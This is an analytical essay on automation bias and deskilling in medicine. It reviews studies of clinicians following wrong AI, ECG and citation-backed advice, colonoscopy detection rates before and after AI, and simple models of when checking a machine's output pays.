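The computer's agreement may have made trainees who already suspected ischaemia sure enough to act. They may also have felt that ignoring a printed warning would be hard to justify if the patient died. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it used only one ECG, so the effect might be smaller in other cases. But it shows that researchers who score only the diagnosis can miss some of the harm, because the trainees' readings gave no sign that the computer had influenced anyone.

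### How often doctors give up a right answer

Researchers say a doctor has accepted a "negative consultation" when she gives up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review of automation bias in health care by Goddard and colleagues found that this happened at rates of 6% to 11%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes one study in which clinicians dropped a correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which estimated that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

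Rosbach and colleagues' own result was in the same range. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct one in 38, or about 7% of the 560.

That 7% is a poor measure of how well pathologists resisted wrong advice, because most of the 560 assessments could not have produced this kind of error. It could occur only when the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. If that happened in 150 cases, for example, pathologists would have given up the right answer in about a quarter of them. The study also had no comparison group that repeated the task without the AI, so some pathologists might have crossed the threshold anyway because people's estimates vary from day to day.

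The AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The average error can therefore fall even when harmful switches outnumber helpful ones at the point where the estimate affects a patient's treatment. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each half of the experiment. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

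Doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

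Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians given errors also made the correct diagnosis their first choice less often, by 18.3 points. Both differences are averages over all six cases. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the differences in the flawed cases were about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points.

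The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. All the physicians had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped. At most, it shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after taking it.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often try to make language models easier to check by having them cite their sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested how physicians use such citations. The study's system, CORA, searches medical texts for relevant passages and uses a language model to write an answer based on them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer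 with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and chose whether to change their own.

After physicians saw CORA's advice, the share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. In six of the 23 harmful changes, CORA had given the right answer, so its errors can't explain those. The physicians may have misread something or had second thoughts.

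The study's figures imply this breakdown of who was right before the physicians saw the advice:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

Chanda and colleagues turned these counts into two rates with Schemmer and colleagues' before-and-after method. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who had been wrong adopted CORA's right answer:

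110/171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who had been right kept their answer when CORA was wrong:

31/48 = 64.6%

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians were far from perfect, but they did not follow CORA blindly.

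The result changes when one separates the cases by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, a citation that seemed to support CORA cut the rate at which physicians kept their answers from 92% to 34.8%. They gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they saw such a citation. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

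The table also shows that physicians had some ability to tell right advice from wrong when it had no apparent support, accepting 34% of the right answers and 8% of the wrong ones. With apparent support, they accepted 77% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The citations made physicians much more willing to change their minds, but when a citation seemed convincing, they were not much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

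This does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in. They judged each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have judged the passage more generously, which would be another case of reading the evidence to fit the advice. The numbers are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of resistance is 17% to 53% when the passage seemed to support the answer and 79% to 100% when it did not, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

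### When following the machine is sensible

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be justified reliance on a machine that is right more often than the doctor. Chanda and colleagues' figures make it possible to test this. A physician who always followed CORA would have lost the 48 cases in which only the physician was right and gained the 171 in which only CORA was:

(521 − 48 + 171)/736 = 644/736 = 87.5%

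That is almost 5 percentage points better than the 82.6% that physicians achieved with CORA's help. The physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, but they failed to adopt its right answer 61 times. They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

It was also reasonable for physicians to give more weight to answers with citations that seemed to support them. Among the disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support its answer, and still right in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Physicians resisted 92% of the wrong answers without apparent support, partly because they rejected most advice of that kind. In doing so, they kept 23 right answers of their own but turned down 33 right answers from CORA.

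Other studies also suggest that doctors often defer too little. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) had 892 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers read 30 ECGs twice, the second time with a computer interpretation. Accuracy rose by 15.1 points on average, and by 10.9 points among doctors training as cardiologists. Participants also took 52 seconds less per ECG. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since they had already seen the ECGs, but probably not most of it.

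Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model would probably have done better if they had adopted its answers more often.

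Doctors have more reason to defer to machines as the machines improve. Medical Economics reports that o3, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians reviewed 302 of those cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 15.9%. With a gap that large, a doctor who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would usually be wrong.

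But a doctor has to know that the machine is better at the task at hand. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough relevant material, 45.5% of their original collection. A physician who learned to trust CORA on these questions might trust it too much on the rest. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI was highly accurate on only about half the images, and harmful switches across the treatment threshold outnumbered helpful ones.

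Deference is also harder to defend when the doctor can see evidence that the machine is wrong. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians may have behaved reasonably, because the disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. These reasons could justify following the labels for the first few patients, but they are weaker after 60, and they do not explain why physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

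Counting every mistake equally also favours deference. Compared with what the physicians did, always following CORA would have added 67 right answers and lost 31. (Physicians did not adopt 61 of CORA's right answers, and they gave up six of their own although CORA agreed with them.) But if the 31 new errors were on average more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 old ones, always following CORA would have been worse for patients. This could happen if CORA's errors included treatments that any dermatologist would recognise as dangerous, while the physicians' own errors mostly concerned harmless rashes. The study did not measure harm, so it can't show whether this was the case.

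A physician who always defers to CORA provides no oversight, so all 92 of its errors would get through, including the 31 that physicians stopped. If these physicians had always chosen the better of their own first answer and CORA's, they would have got 692 answers right, or 94%. That is 6.5 percentage points above CORA's own accuracy, but their actual accuracy was almost 5 points below CORA's.

### From test questions to patients

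A multiple-choice question always includes the right answer among its options, and someone has already selected the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to find those facts herself. If she disagrees with the machine, she can order a test, ask a colleague or wait a day. She also has more to lose from a mistake. All this might make her better at catching errors than the experiments suggest.

Other differences suggest the opposite, that doctors defer more at work than in experiments. Chanda and colleagues had physicians commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, then judge every citation. Few busy doctors would do this for every patient, and clinicians in the study that Columbia DBMI describes deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before judging for themselves. Researchers also include many more errors than a good system would make, such as 12 in 40 in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment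 and three in six in the Pakistani trial. Doctors who notice several errors in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

The lack of a control group can also make advice look more useful than it was. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study might have corrected some of their answers just by reconsidering the questions, and the study had no group that reconsidered them without CORA. This matters less for the 87.5% estimate, which depends only on the physicians' first answers and CORA's.

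*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not conversations in which the doctor is still gathering information. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because advice given during that stage can narrow the doctor's search. When a physician reads a complete written case, the machine's advice cannot lead her to skip a question that would have revealed the right diagnosis, because the answer is already on the page.

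In real clinics, some wrong readings go uncorrected and affect patients' treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined Swedish primary care records for 988 patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them, and physicians failed to correct 36 of those errors. Twelve patients received blood thinners they did not need, which put them at risk of bleeding. The records do not show how many of the 36 ECGs the physicians would have misread without the software. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, trainees who could not see the computer's wrong interpretation still made the same mistake about half as often as those who could.

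## How skills fade when a machine does the work

A doctor can correct a machine's wrong ECG reading only if she can still read an ECG herself. In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because at least four processes can make people perform worse once a machine is gone.

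The most familiar explanation for a decline in doctors' performance is disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that each decision to leave a task to the AI may be reasonable, but many such decisions together erode the skill. Never-skilling looks similar, but the trainee never learned the skill. Others may still have the skill but make less effort to use it because they expect the machine to catch what they miss. Finally, a project that introduces a machine may also give doctors feedback on their results, which makes them better than usual, and they return to their usual level when the project ends.

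| Process | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Disuse | Unaided performance falls below the person's own earlier level, falls further the longer they go without practice, and stays low even when they try hard |
| Never-skilling | Trainees who learned with the machine do worse unaided than similar trainees who learned without it |
| Reduced effort | Performance drops within days, people search less, and they recover quickly once they have a strong reason to try |
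| End of feedback | Performance rises above the starting level while the feedback lasts, then returns to that level and stops there |

Few studies can tell all four apart, because that requires a measurement from before the machine arrived and a comparison group that never had it. The difference matters because more practice would help a doctor who has forgotten how to find a polyp, but not one who knows how and isn't looking.

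### The Leeds doctors after the trial

Some of the earliest evidence of what happens when doctors lose a diagnostic aid comes from the Leeds program for abdominal pain. In 1974 de Dombal and his colleagues reported that the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgeons operated fell from 36% to 4% during their trial, then moved back towards its earlier level after the trial ended. In 1975 Wilson and colleagues found that doctors' unaided diagnostic accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while they were getting feedback, then reverted when the feedback stopped.

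Burst appendices became more common and diagnoses less accurate soon after the researchers left, but both only returned to roughly their levels from before the trial. The doctors lost an improvement, and there is no sign that they lost a skill they had brought with them. The earlier figures therefore rule out the conclusion that the doctors had become dependent on the computer, which the last two stages alone would suggest. In de Dombal's first comparison, the treating doctors had not even seen the program's diagnoses, so they could hardly have come to depend on them.

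Neither study had a parallel group of doctors who got no feedback, and the fall from 36% to 4% is suspiciously large. When Adams and colleagues later tested the program in eight hospitals, the share of burst appendices fell by about half. The return to earlier levels still mattered to patients, because a burst appendix is dangerous whatever caused the delay.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel. The main aim is often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

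*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI was on for some dates and off for others. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

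The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Taken at face value, this result means that in about one patient in 17, the doctors found no adenomas where they would previously have found at least one. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

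The fall was very uneven. Budzyń and colleagues' counts give these unaided detection rates for the four centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The two centres that had been finding the most adenomas lost the most. Perhaps their doctors had more skill to lose. But a centre can also have an unusually high rate partly through luck, and its rate will then tend to fall whatever happens next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Without Centre 3, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a gap that chance could produce. (Leaving out the centre with the largest fall is a harsh test, since it would weaken a real effect too.)

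The results for individual doctors raise the same doubt. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. No theory of skill loss predicts a larger drop among women, so a few doctors with very high early rates may account for much of the result. But the rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

### What could have caused the fall

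Disuse is an unlikely explanation. In the three months after the AI arrived, the doctors performed 648 unaided colonoscopies, only 18% fewer than in the three months before. People with decades of experience do not normally forget a skill that quickly while still practising it.

Reduced effort fits the speed of the change better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, argued in a letter to the journal that doctors with AI start looking for its marks instead of polyps.

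However, the Polish doctors knew when the AI was off and had no marks to wait for, so they must have carried a habit over from the days when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues could have tested this idea with withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter times on AI-free days would have pointed to less effort, but the centres' data did not include withdrawal times.

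The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that differences between the groups probably remain even after statistical adjustment. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues more generally that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes over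 the same months.

The detection rate with AI makes this objection stronger. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), which is less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland too, these patients would have had an unaided rate of about 21% with no loss of skill at all:

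25.3% / 1.2 = 21.1%

The actual unaided rate was 22.4%, so a change in the patients could explain the whole fall. But the figures also fit a decline in the doctors' performance that the AI only partly made up for.

Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second reading, and conclude from it that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Doctors in the comparison group may have used AI on other days, which could have made them worse at unaided colonoscopy. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

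The study's other outcomes are weaker evidence against skill loss than some critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers real skill loss hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This matches the proportional fall in the main result, though the measure is noisier. Detection of advanced adenomas did hold steady, but the doctors found only about 49 before and 41 after, too few to reveal a fall of that size. If the doctors did get worse, they may have missed mainly small adenomas, which are less dangerous.

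### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to a true withdrawal study, because the doctors stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

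| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance barely changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but it is also uncertain.

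Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had finished with AI, so any harmful effect may fade once the machine is gone. This would again point to effort or habit, since removing the AI would not by itself bring back a forgotten skill. Other explanations are possible. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they had never relied on it. These figures also would not show whether a doctor had become worse at spotting polyps under 5 mm.

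The Japanese evidence is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, unaided colonoscopies continued alongside assisted ones, but this study lasted three years. It covered 4,712 matched colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

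*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring, but notes that the data came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), found a more worrying pattern in the same data. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. That is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the difference may instead mean that sicker patients were examined in the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

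*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, rated the evidence for deskilling as only a signal, but did not include the Norwegian and Japanese results. With those results included, lasting skill loss among experienced colonoscopists looks unlikely over a year or so. A short-lived fall in attention remains possible, although only the Polish study has found one so far.

### Heart sounds, landings and ledgers

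Better evidence of disuse comes from people who stopped practising for much longer than three months. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had once done part of their work by hand but had left it to software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they could no longer do several routine tasks, as we would expect if skills fade from disuse.

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because some get much more practice than others. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and spend most of each one on autopilot, while short-haul pilots land far more often. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. The long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did, as one would expect if the skill fades without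 use. The researchers did not follow the same pilots over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Stephen Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that some flying skills last better than others. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same holds in medicine, a doctor might still handle the camera well but become worse at noticing that something on the screen is wrong.

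People often cite doctors' skill with the stethoscope as an example of deskilling, but the evidence fits never-skilling better. In 1997 Salvatore Mangione and Linda Nieman played recordings of 12 common heart sounds to 453 trainee doctors and 88 medical students in the United States. The trainees recognised about 20% of the sounds, hardly more than the students did. In 2006 Jasminka Vukanovic-Criley and colleagues found that skill in examining the heart stopped improving after the third year of medical school, except among doctors training as cardiologists. If doctors had learned the skill and then forgotten it, their scores should have risen and later fallen, rather than levelling off early.

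Ultrasound probably contributed to the decline, since a doctor who can order moving images of the heart valves has less reason to learn what a faulty valve sounds like. But hospital stays also became shorter, which gave students less time to listen to patients' hearts. Nobody gave ordinary doctors a comparable test in the 1920s, so it isn't certain how much better they were.

Machines may also undermine confidence without affecting skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who used AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Some felt that they were losing the ability to make a plan by hand, and one physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Someone with these doubts may still be able to recognise an error but let it through. A test of unaided planning would not detect this problem, because there would be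 no AI to disagree with. The evidence comes from interviews with a small number of people.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Never-skilling is easier to study than disuse, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without a machine. Shen and Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All the programmers could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request.

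Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The average score was 50% for programmers who had used the assistant and 67% for the others. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The AI group scored particularly low on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned this skill by running into errors and fixing them on their own.

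How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use:

| Pattern | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% |
| Left the whole task to the AI | 39% |
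| Started alone but gradually left more to the AI | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix errors | 24% |

The first three groups did about as well as people without AI. But the programmers chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn, and each group had only a handful of people. The quiz also came straight after the task and tested knowledge of only one library. The results show that people can complete a task with AI without learning much from it, but not that they would still be behind after a year on the job.

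*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several larger experiments, which had mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, an AI tutor that gave answers raised scores on maths practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes, however, found that access to an assistant improved later unaided scores among 211 people, and that most of the gain remained after a week.

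Fan concludes that the effects of AI help on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that they seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. This explanation is likely but not established, because only some of the trials randomly assigned the kind of help people got. In all of the trials, practice scores with AI were a poor guide to what people could do alone.

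Some of these losses may come from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After brief help from AI, people did worse when working alone and were more likely to give up. The help was too brief for them to have forgotten how to read or reason. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, which makes them less willing to work through a hard problem.

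Medicine has almost no experiments of this kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, AI helps trainees find more adenomas while they use it. These results don't show that trainees become better colonoscopists, and the review lists their later performance without AI as the priority question for research.

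The less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 36.3% after it was removed, but the improvement almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Three of the doctors with lower detection rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average. The two periods were about 17 months apart on average. These doctors may have had little left to learn, or they might have improved more without AI. The trial can't show which, because it had no group of similar doctors who trained without AI.

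### When a lost skill matters

Some lost skills are no longer worth having. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and repair it if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can deal with many of those complications through the same small cuts.

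This is one surgeon's recollection, and Chehade says "many," not "all." A patient whose bleeding can't be controlled through a small cut still needs someone who can open the abdomen. But the example does show that a lost skill is harmless when the new technique becomes good enough to handle its own failures, so that surgeons rarely need the old one as a backup.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, make a similar argument about AI. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less attention on searching each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the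 AI is absent or misleading. The Polish study measured only what doctors lost, so it can't show whether they gained anything in exchange. Yet better exposure of the bowel should also have helped them on days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days.

This argument suggests that a lost skill matters if someone needs it when the machine fails, or to notice that the machine has failed. Judging blood pressure with three fingers meets neither condition. A nurse can replace a broken cuff, and fingers that could miss a pressure of 210 are little use for checking a faulty reading. Reading an ECG meets the second condition, because a doctor who can't read the trace gets no warning when the machine labels a heart attack "normal". Listening to the heart matters for a different reason. An ultrasound scan is usually more informative, but doctors often order one because they have heard a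 murmur.

A doctor's skill helps catch a machine's errors only if it was good enough to detect them before it faded. If even a well-practised doctor would make the machine's remaining mistakes, losing the skill does not weaken oversight, though doctors may still need the skill when the machine breaks down.

### Counting the cost

How much a loss of skill costs patients depends on how often the machine is running. Let *a* be the share of colonoscopies with AI. The overall detection rate is then a weighted average:

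overall rate = *a* × (rate with AI) + (1 − *a*) × (rate without AI)

Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they have AI, as in Poland, and that AI raises this by a fifth, to about 34%. Suppose also that their unaided rate then really does fall to 22.4%. (The actual rate with AI in Poland was only 25.3%, so on those figures no amount of AI would have brought detection back to 28.4%.)

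| Share of colonoscopies with AI | Overall rate if skill stays the same | Overall rate if skill falls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| 99% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

With AI in half of the examinations, the loss of skill slightly outweighs the benefit of the AI, so patients are slightly worse off than before the hospital bought it. The two balance when AI is used in about 52% of examinations. At 90%, the loss of skill reduces detections by six per 1,000 patients, but the hospital still finds far more adenomas than it did before it had AI. At 99%, the loss is too small to see in the table. A hospital that almost always has working AI might reasonably decide that maintaining its doctors' unaided skill is not worth much effort.

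That conclusion depends on the rate with AI staying at 34% however much skill the doctors lose. This is unlikely, because the doctor still has to steer the camera, expose the bowel wall and recognise growths that the AI does not mark. Levartovsky and Kopylov are especially concerned about serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see. AI seems to help less with these than with adenomas. The Polish study left most serrated polyps out of its detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might have been larger if they had counted these polyps, because finding them takes more concentration.

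Suppose fading skill lowers the detection rate with AI by just one point, from 34% to 33%. A hospital that uses AI for 90% of colonoscopies would lose nine detections per 1,000 patients from that drop, and six from the much larger fall in unaided skill. At 99%, it would lose about ten per 1,000 from the drop with AI and fewer than one from the fall in unaided skill. As a hospital's AI runs more reliably, a larger share of the harm from lost skill would therefore come from examinations in which the AI was on and the doctor failed to see what it had missed.

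## Why people check less as a machine proves reliable

A doctor who can read an ECG well will still miss the software's mistakes if she doesn't look at the tracing. Suppose her hospital installs new ECG software. In the first week she compares every printed reading with the tracing and finds few errors. After a few months she looks closely only when a printout surprises her, and after a year she signs most readings at a glance. She checks less without being told to, because each correct reading gives her a little more reason to trust the next one and other patients are waiting.

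Whether she has become complacent depends on what the checks were worth.

### What a check is worth

Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check detects an error when there is one, *L* the loss that catching the error prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, a check pays if:

e × d × L > c

Suppose a doctor takes one minute to check a reading and detects 80% of the software's errors. If 5% of readings are wrong, she catches one error in every 25 checks, so checking is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than 25 minutes of her time. If the software improves until only 0.5% of readings are wrong, she catches one error in every 250 checks, and preventing it has to be worth more than four hours. Preventing a missed heart attack is easily worth that, but preventing a slightly wrong measurement is not. So it makes sense for her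 to check some readings less as the software improves.

However, she may stop checking too early. At the lower error rate, 249 of every 250 checks find no error, so each one seems wasteful even if the 250 together save someone's life. Each check also takes her time immediately, while a missed error harms the patient, perhaps months later in another hospital, and she may never hear about it.

Checks can also do harm, because doctors sometimes change readings that were right. Suppose a doctor wrongly changes 1% of the software's correct readings. (In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, when a physician and the machine were both right, the physician gave up the right answer 1.3% of the time.) If the software's error rate is 5%, she corrects 40 of its 50 errors in every 1,000 readings and introduces about 10 new ones. If the error rate is 0.5%, she corrects only 4 of 5 errors and still introduces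 about 10. At the lower error rate, her patients would be better off if she accepted every reading, unless the errors she corrects are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

### Weaker checking with fewer missed errors

The share of readings with errors that go uncorrected is e × (1 − d), where e is the software's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the doctor catches. Suppose e falls from 5% to 0.5%, and d falls from 80% to 20% because the doctor has grown used to correct readings. The table shows what happens to 10,000 readings.

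| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, careful checking | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| New software, weak checking | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| New software, careful checking | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New software after its error rate returns to 5%, weak checking | 500 | 100 | 400 |

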